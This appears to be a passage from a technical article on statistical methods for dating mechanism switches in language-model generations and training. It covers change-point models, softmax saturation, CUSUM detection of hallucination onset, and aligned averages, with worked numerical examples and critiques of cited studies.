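If $f_A$ and $f_B$ cross at $x_0$, then $g_m(x_0)$ equals their shared height for every $m$, so the density curves for all steps pass through that point. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, credit this fixed-point property to Falmagne, who described it in 1968.

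Suppose a probe score averages 0.2 under addition and 0.8 under repetition, with bell-shaped noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. The two means are exactly two standard deviations apart, so the combined scores show only one peak. If each example switches sharply, the density curves for steps 20, 50 and 80 of the straight-line example all cross at 0.5. If all examples share the same blend of the two mechanisms at each step, the scores form a single bell curve whose centre moves from 0.32 to 0.50 to 0.68. Neighbouring curves then cross at 0.41 and 0.59, and only the outer two cross at 0.5.

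*Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* (van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton, 2016) tests for a fixed point by estimating a smooth density for each participant in each condition, finding where each pair of curves crosses, and checking whether the crossing points differ systematically. For a language model, prompts could replace participants and steps could replace conditions. The test can mislead in three cases. If the conditions barely differ, it finds no difference in crossing points, and this counts as support for a mixture. If the two groups lie very far apart, the curves cross where there are hardly any data, so the crossing point is hard to estimate, though two peaks will usually be visible. Most seriously, the fixed-point property fails if $f_A$ or $f_B$ itself changes between conditions. A fixed point is necessary for a mixture but doesn't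 prove one, although van Maanen and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that one would occur by chance.

Couto and colleagues measured how well the test works using the response times of 44 people who chose between lotteries, sometimes told to calculate expected values and sometimes told to follow their preference. They resampled these data to build sets of three artificial conditions in which the proportions of the two strategies either varied or stayed the same. The test's AUC for telling the two kinds of set apart was at most 64 per cent, where guessing gives 50. It fell to chance when the proportions varied together with the stage of the experiment, because people got faster over time.

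That is a poor result, and the second problem seems likely to arise in generations too, because a readout may well drift as the text grows, even when the mechanism stays the same. Larger samples would make the estimated curves more precise (Couto and colleagues used at most 40 trials per person and condition) but wouldn't remove the drift. When a researcher can measure the same text at two steps, comparing them requires fewer assumptions, so the fixed-point test is mainly useful when each text yields only one measurement.

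### Readouts that saturate

Every statistic so far depends on the readout being roughly proportional to the mechanism share. Answer probabilities often aren't. The network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If only two answers are in play and their scores differ by $\lambda$, the probability of the higher-scoring one when $\lambda$ is positive, and of the lower-scoring one when it is negative, is

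$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda}}, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The quantity $\lambda$ is called the log-odds. A change in $\lambda$ has a large effect on $p$ when $p$ is near 0.5 and hardly any when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

Suppose the log-odds of 85 against 95 rise evenly from −10 to +10 over 100 steps, or 0.2 per step. The probability climbs from 0.1 (log-odds of −2.2) to 0.9 (log-odds of +2.2) in about 22 steps. It is only 0.007 at step 25 and 0.993 by step 75. A plot of the probability looks like a fairly abrupt switch between two stable states, although the log-odds change by the same amount at every step.

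This can happen with a true blend of mechanisms, in which addition pushes towards 95, repetition towards 85, and the two contributions add up. If the result is $\lambda = 20\,(s - 0.5)$, a share of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.12 and a share of 0.6 gives 0.88. The model's most likely answer changes quickly even though the shift between mechanisms is gradual.

Saturation also distorts the spread across generations. If the shares at one step form a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 and the probabilities one of about 0.31. The histogram of probabilities then has two peaks, as it does for any bell curve of log-odds centred on 0 with a standard deviation above $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the log-odds of each generation drift at 0.2 per step but cross zero at steps spread evenly over the text, the standard deviation of the probabilities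 at step 50 is 0.45, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.50 of sharp switches.

A related effect appears in research on mood. *The Affective Ising Model* compares models of how people's self-reported feelings fluctuate, using a coefficient that is supposed to exceed 0.556 when a distribution has two peaks. The coefficient averaged 0.61 for people's reports. It was only about 0.4 for a simple model in which mood fluctuates around one resting level, but it rose when the response scale had a lower and an upper limit.

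In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) attribute sudden jumps in a language model to saturation. They study jumps between updates during fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model), not between positions in a text. They trained SmolLM-360M, a small model, on ten sentences whose correct next word has a near-synonym, as "longing" has "yearning". After each update, they scored the model's preference using its token probabilities and the similarity of the words' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. For "longing", the score's largest change in one update was 33.7 times its average change, compared with 4.3 times for "purpose". When the score for "longing" jumped by 0.69, the gap they measured between the two words before the softmax grew by only 0.009. They conclude that the jump arises entirely in the softmax.

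Their numbers don't support this. They computed the gap with embeddings scaled to equal length, but the model's token scores also depend on length. In the same update, the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, an increase of 2.9 in log-odds, so the jump remains on the unsaturated scale. They also report that the score reached 0.95, although its formula allows only about 0.3 for this pair of words. When they froze the embeddings and trained only small added matrices, the jumps disappeared in two of three models, but all ten sentences still jumped in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which they can't explain. Saturation is a real hazard, but this study is not good evidence of it.

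### Log-odds near certainty

Plotting the log-odds next to the probabilities shows saturation, but log-odds are hard to interpret when the model is almost certain. A rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91, although it hardly affects what the model writes. A few generations with extreme log-odds can also dominate the average.

Estimating log-odds from sampled answers makes this worse. If all five sampled answers are 85, the estimated log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half an answer to each count, which gives $\ln(5.5/0.5) \approx 2.4$, but this is the highest value five answers can produce. Steady drift beyond that point would look like a plateau, as it did with the probability. With 100 answers the limit is about 5.3, and the sampling error grows from about 0.2 at a probability of 0.5 to about 1 at 0.99. Computing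 the log-odds from the network's own token scores avoids the sampling error.

If the probability jumps while the log-odds change steadily, that suggests saturation, but a jump on both scales needs another explanation. The log-odds can also jump while the probability looks flat. On an unaltered text, for example, a model's probability for 95 might rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 when it switches from adding to repeating, which would double the log-odds from 4.6 to 9.2.

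## How is the switch time of a single generation estimated?

Suppose one generation of the addition example continues for ten steps after it first states the sum. At each step, a researcher changes the written 95 to 85, cuts the text there, makes the model answer five times, and discards those answers before the text continues. An answer of 85 suggests that the model is repeating the written sum. Over the ten steps, the number of such answers is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 5, so the switch seems to happen at step 6. A change-point model uses these counts to estimate the switch time and its uncertainty.

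### One change point in a row of counts

The simplest model assumes that an answer is 85 with one fixed probability before the switch time $\tau$ and with another from $\tau$ on. If $c$ of the $n$ answers in a segment are 85, the best-fitting probability is $c/n$, and the segment's log-likelihood is

$$\ell(c, n) = c \ln\frac{c}{n} + (n-c)\ln\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right),$$

where $0 \ln 0$ counts as 0. (The binomial coefficients are the same for every cut, so they can stay out.) For a cut at step 6, the two segments contain 2 of 25 and 23 of 25 answers of 85. Each contributes −6.97, which makes −13.9 in total. The other cuts do worse:

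| Switch time | 85s before | 85s from then on | Log-likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 25 of 45 | −30.9 | below 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 24 of 40 | −30.2 | below 0.0001 |
| 4 | 1 of 15 | 24 of 35 | −25.5 | below 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 24 of 30 | −19.0 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 2 of 25 | 23 of 25 | −13.9 | 0.984 |
| 7 | 6 of 30 | 19 of 20 | −19.0 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 11 of 35 | 14 of 15 | −25.5 | below 0.0001 |
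| 9 | 16 of 40 | 9 of 10 | −30.2 | below 0.0001 |
| 10 | 20 of 45 | 5 of 5 | −30.9 | below 0.0001 |
| No change | 25 of 50 | – | −34.7 | – |

The posterior in the table assumes that all nine switch times are equally likely beforehand. For each switch time, the likelihood is averaged over all values the two probabilities could have, with equal weight from 0 to 1. Each segment then contributes a factor of $c!\,(n-c)!/(n+1)!$, and step 6 gets 98.4 per cent. Exponentiating the log-likelihoods and dividing each result by the total is quicker and puts 98.7 per cent on step 6, but it treats the two fitted probabilities as if they were known.

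A fair comparison between a change and no change averages the likelihood of the data over all nine cuts and all probabilities. Using only the best cut would favor a change, because the best of nine cuts always fits at least as well as no cut. Even after averaging, the data are about 12 million times more likely with a change than without one, a ratio called a Bayes factor.

A large Bayes factor shows that the share changed, but the change may not have happened in one step. Counts that climb steadily (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5) also favour a change point, by about 100 to 1. Their posterior is more spread out, though, with only 34 per cent on step 6, which is again the most probable cut, and about 15 per cent on each of steps 4, 5, 7 and 8.

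The posterior also spreads out if the jump is small. With probabilities of 0.08 and 0.92 and five answers per step, putting the cut one step too late lowers the log-likelihood by an average of $5 \times 0.84 \times \ln(0.92/0.08) \approx 10$. With 0.3 and 0.7, the drop is only 1.7, so a neighbouring step typically has nearly a fifth of the true step's weight. A drop of 10 would then require about 30 answers per step.

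The same calculation works on unaltered text, using counts of the answers the model gives. It then estimates when the preferred answer changed, but the mechanism may have switched at another step or not at all.

### Several change points

A generation that goes back to adding as a check has more than one change point. Every additional cut improves the fit, so penalised segmentation charges a fixed price $\beta$ per cut and looks for the cheapest set of cuts. If $C(s+1, t)$ is the cost of treating steps $s+1$ to $t$ as one segment (its negative log-likelihood), the lowest total cost up to step $t$ is

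$$F(t) = \min_{s < t}\,\bigl[F(s) + C(s+1, t) + \beta\bigr], \qquad F(0) = -\beta.$$

A single left-to-right pass through the text finds the optimum, but in a long text there are many candidates $s$ to try at each step. The algorithm PELT (pruned exact linear time) permanently drops a candidate as soon as $F(s) + C(s+1,t) \ge F(t)$, because from then on a cut at $t$ will do at least as well as one at $s$. The result is still exact, and when changes occur regularly, the running time grows linearly with the length of the text.

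In the worked example, the first cut improves the log-likelihood by 20.7. Any number of further cuts improves it by less than 0.7 per cut on average, so any penalty between 0.7 and 20.7 gives the same single switch. Real data are rarely this clear, so the number of switches found usually depends on the penalty.

Bayesian change-point models put a prior on the number of changes instead of a penalty on each change. They return a probability for each number of changes and, for each step, the probability that a change happened there. Calculating these exactly often takes too much computation, so programs sample many plausible segmentations and count how often each step appears as a change point.

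### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) were, as far as they knew, the first to apply such models to text generation, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They looked for "forking tokens", single tokens where substituting a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome.

Forking Paths Analysis starts from one text that GPT-3.5 writes by always taking its most probable token. At every position, it considers up to ten tokens that each have a probability of at least 5 per cent. It inserts each token, samples 30 continuations, and uses a second model to extract their final answers. Weighting the answers by the probability of the token that led to them gives an outcome distribution for each position. The paper's formula also weights each continuation by its own probability, which favours likely continuations twice, since sampling already produces them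 more often.

Bigelow and colleagues then reduced each distribution to one number, its distance from the starting distribution. They used BEAST, a Bayesian program, to divide the series of distances into straight-line segments, each with its own level and slope. They accepted that a change had occurred if the Bayes factor for at least one change exceeded 9.

In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34. There the model generated "Mia", although "Robin" had also been likely, and almost all later continuations ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The text is enough to explain this sharp change in the likely outcome, because "Mia" made other answers very unlikely. The change is no reason to think that the model began using different components at token 34.

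How often the method found a change varied widely with the task:

| Task | Texts with at least one change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Writing a story towards one of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 0% |

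The high figure for last letters is less striking because, in many of these texts, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model spelled out the answer. In those texts, the change point marks the answer rather than an earlier decision.

The reduction to one distance can hide switches. If a model first favours C, then A, then B, each with certainty, the distance from the start jumps at the move to A and stays the same at the move to B. BEAST also rescales its input, which produced false change points in texts where almost nothing changed. To suppress them, Bigelow and colleagues tuned a noise setting by hand and added random noise with a variance of 0.03 to the series. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 on a scale that ends at 1.41, which is enough to hide a modest change.

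A change-point analysis also covers only the path the model took. The team separately estimated the probability that a text would reach its end without a sampled token that would have redirected it. This probability averaged between 0.13 and 0.33 across the seven tasks and had almost no correlation with the number of change points.

Analyzing each text took about a million tokens and cost around two dollars, so the team used only about 30 questions per task. Ten to 20 continuations per token would have given nearly the same number of change points as 30.

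### Fewer samples with Forking Fast

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce the computation this requires. An autonomous AI agent, Silico, carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a small subset of MMLU, and tested two models with 8 billion parameters. It resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only at every sentence for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes much longer texts. With 200 continuations per likely token, this came to 1.77 billion tokens. Two questions got 1,000 continuations each.

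Those two questions give the clearest view of a single text without the noise. The outcome distribution stays flat or drifts slowly over long stretches separated by sharp changes at a few positions. Many of the jumps that appear with 20 or 30 continuations come from sampling.

To measure the noise, the study split the continuations into separate groups and compared the groups' distributions. The distance between them fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations. On logarithmic axes, the slopes were between −0.46 and −0.49, compared with −0.5 in theory. Independent samples from the same cut text must follow this pattern, so the result mainly confirms that the procedure works.

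It does justify a multinomial cost for PELT, which extends the binomial calculation above to more than two answers. If $c_k$ of the $n$ answers in a segment are answer $k$, the cost is

$$C = -\sum_k c_k \ln\frac{c_k}{n}.$$

PELT first cuts the text into segments. Within each segment, the method then pools the counts of neighbouring positions, giving nearer ones more weight. Cross-validation sets PELT's penalty and the pooling width. The method fits four fifths of the continuations, checks how well the fit predicts the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth.

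The cuts matter for dating a switch because pooling without them blurs sharp changes, so the smoothing problem recurs within a single generation. This blurring barely affects an accuracy score averaged over all positions, and pooling without cuts kept 93 to 96 per cent of the overall gain in accuracy. But in one DeepSeek text, the error (half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and reference probabilities) was 0.27 without cuts and 0.009 with them.

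At every-token resolution in Llama, five continuations with smoothing were as accurate as about 110 without it:

| Continuations per likely token | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 times | 5.0 times | 4.9 times |
| 30 | 7.3 times | 3.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 100 | 1.6 times | 1.0 times | 1.1 times |

These gains are averages over whole texts, most of which are flat. When a sharp change was defined as a difference of at least 0.10 between adjacent positions, smoothing improved the estimates within ten tokens of one. At a threshold of 0.15 it no longer helped, and at 0.20, which 21 questions reached, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. So smoothing helps least around the largest switches, although these are also the easiest to see in raw data.

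Coarse spacing between sampled tokens increases the error more. With 30 continuations, the error near sharp changes was 0.067 when the study sampled every fourth token, 0.094 for every eighth and 0.159 for every sixteenth. Even wider spacing hardly increased the error, because by then the estimate missed the change altogether.

The 90 per cent credible intervals for the outcome probabilities understate the uncertainty. They contained the reference value only 48 to 64 per cent of the time, and *Forking Fast* recommends ignoring them. One likely reason is that they are computed as if the detected cuts were certain. A posterior over cuts, like the one in the worked example, would give a better error range for the switch time itself.

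The study also found that ruptures, a widely used software library, silently replaces a cost function supplied in the wrong format with a least-squares cost and returns different cuts. Least squares was almost as accurate as the multinomial cost when cross-validation had tuned the penalty for it, so the danger probably comes from applying a penalty chosen for one cost to the other.

A researcher who can assume a single, permanent switch can find it with fewer tests than sampling at every step would take. Testing the middle step shows which half contains the switch, and repeating this finds it among 100 steps with about seven tests. But the search would not reveal whether the model had switched back and forth.

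### Four definitions of the switch time

Many studies date a switch with a simple rule instead of a change-point model. Applied to the worked example, the common rules agree. They come apart if the ninth count is 1 instead of 4:

| Rule | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely single change point | 6 | 6 |
| Largest single rise | 6 | 10 |
| Last change of the majority answer | 6 | 10 |
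| First step after which the majority answer never changes | 6 | 10 |
| Centre of a fitted sigmoid | 5.5 | between 5 and 6 |

In the second row of counts, the change-point model still gives step 6 a probability of about 94 per cent, because it treats the low count as noise around the later level. If the language model really went back to adding at step 9, then step 10 is a sensible estimate of a different quantity, the time of the generation's last switch.

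For forced answers, Scalena and colleagues use the largest single rise. They pick the sentence after which the probability of the leading answer increases most. This rule is easy to compute, but it returns a sentence even if the probability climbs steadily. It can also pick the wrong event, because the leading answer may be a confident guess that the model later drops. They kept only texts in which the model failed without reasoning and in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Every text therefore contained a substantial rise, but that rise could be spread over several sentences.

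*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dates the decision by the last change in the forced answer. Other studies describe the same date as the first step after which the answer never changes, and differ mainly in what else they require. Zhang and colleagues require the leading answer to match the model's eventual one and its log-odds to be at least 2 at the first such step. Raising this margin from 2 to 4 has little effect on the date if the log-odds make a large jump, but moves it by ten steps if they drift upwards by 0.2 per step, so it is worth computing the date with several margins.

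*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) dates commitment to a point only if every later forced answer is correct, so a generation that settles on a wrong sum has no commitment date.

The centre of a fitted sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) is the step where the curve has covered half the distance between its two levels:

$$y(t) = a + \frac{b-a}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_{50})}}.$$

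Here $a$ and $b$ are the levels, $k$ is the steepness and $t_{50}$ is the centre. One odd value hardly moves the centre, since all the data contribute to it, but the centre is unreliable if the data don't show both levels. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) fits such curves to four raters' scores over the turns of a conversation. The centre is 2.5 turns for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95 per cent interval 2.4 to 2.7) and 12.8 turns for GPT-5.1 Thinking (2.4 to 22.9). These are fits to the raters' consensus, not to single generations.

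A sigmoid also fits a perfect step if $k$ is large enough, so a good fit isn't evidence of a gradual transition. *The Ignition Index* (2026), which fits sigmoids across a network's layers, therefore also fits a step function and reports that the data are compatible with both unless the step fits clearly better.

### Rules that require permanence date switches too late

Suppose a study takes one readout per step, 5 per cent of readouts are wrong at random, and a generation has 50 readouts from the switch to the end of the text. A rule that requires the answer never to change again can find the right step only if all 50 are correct, which has probability $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$.

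In the other 92 per cent of cases, the last wrong readout determines the estimated date. On average, only about 15 correct readouts follow it, and only 19 when there are 200 readouts after the switch. So in long texts the estimated date depends almost entirely on where the text ends. A researcher who plotted these dates would conclude that models commit late, and would find even later dates in longer texts.

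Datta and colleagues noticed many short-lived changes, in which the forced answer moves to another option and returns within three sentences. They filter these out with the hold-for-$k$ rule, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared in $k$ consecutive readouts. With an error rate of 5 per cent and $k = 3$, three wrong readouts in a row are rare. The rule detects a real switch two steps late, but subtracting this delay gives the exact switch time in about 81 per cent of cases. A single change-point model does about equally well, with mostly small errors.

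For Qwen3-4B on problems with numerical answers, the filter reduced the average number of changes per text from 7.2 to 1.6. The average number of tokens after the last change rose from 847 to 1,193, which means that much of what the unfiltered rule counted as deliberation came before only a brief fluctuation in the readout. The two averages cover slightly different sets of texts, because they apparently include only texts with at least one change, and filtering leaves some with none. On a task where the model wrote search queries, the average number of tokens after the last change fell from 148 to 107. These texts were much shorter, so the delay that the filter itself adds may account for some of the drop.

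The errors needn't be random. Dalton gave three versions of Olmo-3 parts of written additions and asked for the sum immediately. The answers always used the most probable tokens. The models could often give the sum before any working, but they were wrong through much of the middle and correct again near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8 per cent of texts in any group had reached the point after which every answer was correct. A model interrupted in the middle of a column may well give a partial result because the text was about to state it. The point after which every answer is correct then marks the end of the working, although the sum may have been available much earlier.

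Requiring the switch to be permanent is less of a problem when the readout has no sampling noise, as with the exact log-odds that Zhang and colleagues use. But any bias toward dating the switch too late carries over to later analyses, including averages of examples aligned by their estimated switch times.

### Detecting a switch while the model is still writing

All these estimates use the whole text. A monitor that has to react during writing sees only the part up to the current step, and it has to trade speed against false alarms. The standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the sum becomes negative:

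$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_B(x_t)}{f_A(x_t)}\right).$$

As before, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probability densities of the readout under the two mechanisms. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. A threshold of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ keeps false alarms at least 100 steps apart on average.

If the probability of answering 85 is 0.08 before the switch and 0.92 after it, each 85 adds 2.4 to the sum and each 95 subtracts 2.4. In the worked example, the sum is 0 through step 5 and jumps to 7.3 at step 6, which triggers the alarm immediately. With only one answer per step, triggering the alarm would take two 85s in a row, so it would come at least one step late.

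Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies this theory to hallucinations, passages in which a model makes up facts. The data are texts from the RAGTruth collection in which human annotators marked such passages. Itkin models the texts as a Markov chain with two states, faithful and hallucinated. The next token is hallucinated with probability 0.004 after a faithful token and 0.907 after a hallucinated one, so a hallucinated passage lasts $1/(1 - 0.907) \approx 11$ tokens on average. Making the probabilities depend on more of the preceding tokens, up to three more, improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.35 per cent per added token.

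If each hallucinated token supplies $D$ units of evidence on average, and false alarms are on average $\gamma$ tokens apart, the mean detection delay cannot be much shorter than $\ln\gamma / D$ when $\gamma$ is large. Itkin estimates $D$ at 3.5 from 33 measurements per token, such as the token's probability. With $\gamma = 100$, the approximate minimum is 1.3 tokens. This is rough because the formula assumes long delays and treats successive tokens as independent.

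Actual detectors were far slower. At the same false-alarm rate, a recurrent neural network combined with CUSUM took 11.5 tokens on average to raise the alarm, but it detected only 24 per cent of the onsets. A linear classifier took 30.8 tokens and detected 31 per cent. A more flexible classifier that also scores one token at a time took 17.9 tokens, so most of the network's speed advantage over the linear classifier came from scoring single tokens better rather than from accumulating evidence.

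The short average delays exclude the onsets that the detectors missed. If each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the averages rise to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even an 11-token delay is long, because under Itkin's chain about two thirds of the passages end within that time. The allowed false-alarm rate is also high, at roughly one per text of about 120 tokens.

Probes can serve as monitors too. Scalena and colleagues' probes were tested on a set of 500 mathematics problems. In 4 to 27 per cent of texts, depending on the model, the first signal of a final answer fell on the sentence with the largest rise, and in 2 to 16 per cent it fell before that sentence. A signal a few sentences late is good enough for stopping a model early, but too imprecise for an experiment that disables components just before and just after a switch.

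Itkin's estimates don't show how often models switch mechanisms, because the labels describe the text. A network could produce a false sentence with the same components it uses for a true one, and it could switch components in the middle of a faithful passage. The persistence of 0.907 may be high partly because annotators tend to mark whole phrases rather than single tokens.

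## What happens when examples are lined up by their switch times?

Once each generation has an estimated switch time, a researcher can average again without blurring the switches. They shift every generation so that its switch lies at zero, and then average the shares at equal distances from it:

$$A(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(\hat\tau_i + u).$$

Here $\hat\tau_i$ is the estimated switch time of example $i$, and $u$ counts steps from it. Suppose three generations of the addition example switch sharply at steps 3, 5 and 7. The ordinary average rises by a third at each of those steps, while the aligned average is 0 up to $u = -1$ and 1 from $u = 0$ on. If all three generations instead blend along the same ramp, which passes 0.5 at step 5, alignment shifts them all by the same amount, so the transition is exactly as wide in the aligned average as in the ordinary one.

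The researcher compares the widths of the ordinary and aligned averages. For the 2-token transitions that gave an ordinary average 20.1 tokens wide, the aligned average is 2 tokens wide if the switch times are exact. A much narrower aligned average suggests that the transitions are short and happen at different steps in different texts.

The edges of the aligned average are less reliable than its centre. The generation that switches at step 3 has only two earlier steps, so only the other two generations contribute at $u = -3$. The average therefore includes different texts at different points, which can bend the curve, as it did in David's data. Plotting only the distances from the switch that every generation covers avoids this.

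The aligned average can also hide differences between generations. Suppose 80 of 100 generations switch in one step and 20 climb steadily over 40 steps. The aligned average rises by 0.1 before the switch, by 0.8 at it and by 0.1 after it. The curve would be the same if all 100 generations climbed steadily by 0.1, jumped by 0.8 and then climbed by another 0.1.

### Backward learning curves

Psychologists have aligned learners like this since 1953, when Hayes proposed the backward learning curve. It sets the point where each learner reaches a fixed criterion to zero, then averages the learners' performance before and after that point. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrate the method with 50 simulated learners who each complete 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner jumps from about 50 per cent correct to nearly 100 per cent. The jump comes in block 50 on average,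 with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The ordinary average rises gradually, but it jumps when Smith and Ell align the learners at the start of a long run of blocks with at least five of six answers correct.

People who learned to sort striped patterns by a rule showed a similar jump. Their accuracy rose by 0.40 between two neighbouring blocks. It averaged 0.56 before the criterion and 0.97 after it.

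The criterion adds to such a jump. The block just before the run always has a lower score, because if it had contained five correct answers, the run would have started one block earlier. To measure this effect, Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner with known accuracies before and after the switch, 10,000 times each, with 20 blocks on either side to average. In a second experiment with people, they had observed averages of 0.55 before the switch and 0.96 after it. The simulated learners that produced these averages had true accuracies close to the same values.

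The last block before the criterion is more biased than these averages. A learner with a true accuracy of 0.55 gets five or six answers right in 16 per cent of blocks by luck, and without those blocks the expected score is 0.49. So the alignment probably accounts for about 0.06 of the rise between neighbouring blocks, which is less than half of it.

Any change in these simulated learners was abrupt, so the simulation measures how much alignment exaggerates a real jump. It can't show whether alignment would also make gradual learning look like a jump. To test this, Smith and Ell ran ALCOVE, a model that learns categories through small adjustments from trial to trial, with 8,960 parameter combinations. They concluded that ALCOVE can't reproduce the human jumps.

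### Time warping in neuroscience

A single shift isn't always enough to align recordings of neurons, because an animal repeating a task may take a different amount of time between a cue, a movement and a reward on each trial. Time warping therefore also stretches and compresses the time axis of each trial.

Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, review methods that find these warps from neural activity alone. In one example, researchers recorded from the motor cortex of rats that pressed a lever. Aligning the trials on the lever press hid a rhythm of about seven cycles per second in one neuron's activity, because the rhythm was not locked to the movement. The rhythm appeared when the researchers aligned the trials with warps fitted only to other neurons recorded at the same time, so it can't come from fitting this neuron's own noise.

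In the original study of this method, *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings*, Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020) report that variations in timing are correlated across neurons recorded together. They warn that without warping, researchers may systematically underestimate how precisely neurons time their activity.

For language models, it is useful to estimate switch times from one readout and average a different one. For example, a researcher could estimate the times from one group of attention heads and then plot the average contributions of the rest. Stretching the time axis is less suitable because it changes the width of the transition the researcher wants to measure.

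### Aligned learning curves in language model training

The largest demonstration of aligned averages in language models concerns their training, not their generations. Wang and colleagues wanted to know why a model's average loss falls so smoothly. The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so it falls as the model learns to predict that token. The average loss approximately follows a power law:

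$$L(a) = k\,a^{-\alpha} + E,$$

where $a$ is the amount of training, $E$ is a floor, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Each token's loss might itself follow a power law. Alternatively, each might drop abruptly, with different tokens dropping at different times.

In this study, an example is one token of a fixed validation text together with the text before it, and a step is a step of training. Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss:

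$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \frac{\Delta_i}{1 + e^{\lambda_i (a - \tau_i)}}.$$

The loss falls by $\Delta_i$ to a final level $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The centre $\tau_i$ is the token's learning time, and $\lambda_i$ sets the steepness. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the fall takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$ steps.

The downward slope of this curve is a single bump, which the paper calls a learning pulse. Its peak lies at $\tau_i$ and its area is $\Delta_i$. Wang and colleagues shifted each pulse so that its peak was at time zero, then averaged the pulses to get a shared pulse $g$. They also counted how many tokens had each learning time, which gave a distribution $p$. If the pulses have roughly the same shape, the convolution of $p$ and $g$ should reproduce the slope of the average loss.

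They first did this for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. When they sorted the validation tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the pulses of the groups had very similar shapes. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later on. This distribution and the shared pulse shape together closely reproduced the slope of the average loss.

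The full study comprises more than 110 runs:

| What varies | Runs | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | Main run and 2 repeats | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

The largest model was therefore trained on only a thirtieth of the largest data set. When the amount of data or the model size varies, the points on a token's curve also come from separately trained networks. A sharp drop in such a curve means that slightly more data or a slightly larger model makes the token predictable, not that a single network changed suddenly.

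### What the sigmoid assumes in advance

A sigmoid has two plateaus and one transition between them. If a token's loss falls in two stages or never levels off, the fit still returns one learning time. The fit doesn't force the transition to be short, because a small $\lambda_i$ can describe a slow decline. But the paper approximates each pulse by the slope of the fitted sigmoid, which is always symmetric and single-peaked, so some of the similarity between the aligned pulses comes from the choice of curve.

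The close reconstruction isn't evidence of short transitions either, because the convolution also works with broad pulses, provided that their shape doesn't depend on the learning time. In four small models with 19 million parameters, the reconstruction explained between 95.5 and 98.8 per cent of the variance in the slope. This supports the claim that early and late tokens have similar pulses on average, but is weak evidence of how abruptly a typical token is learned. Averages over groups have the same limitation. The average pulses of seven kinds of text, including code and mathematics, were almost identical, but each kind could contain the same mixture of short and long transitions.

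Judging abruptness requires looking at the raw losses. Wang and colleagues plotted 50 raw loss curves, five from each of ten intervals of learning time, and in each curve most of the change happens in a limited part of training. They chose the examples using a fixed rule, but the rule selected tokens with a strong signal, which are the most likely to show a clear drop. They also released a million raw loss curves, so others can check other examples.

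For a few tokens, they compared runs with different random seeds. Each token's loss fell at similar times across the runs. This is good evidence that the learning times are real, because drops caused by noise would not occur at the same point in different runs. A stronger test would be to use the learning times from one run to align the losses from another.

The synthetic data are cleaner. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic expressions with difficulty levels from one to ten and measured the loss only on the answer. The raw losses stayed near a common starting level, fell within a limited interval and ended near zero. When all difficulties were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. This supports the idea that the distribution of learning times shapes the average curve. But the raw curves already look like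 steps, so this test doesn't show what result the method would give if learning were gradual. Testing that would require generating noisy, gradual curves and running the same analysis on them.

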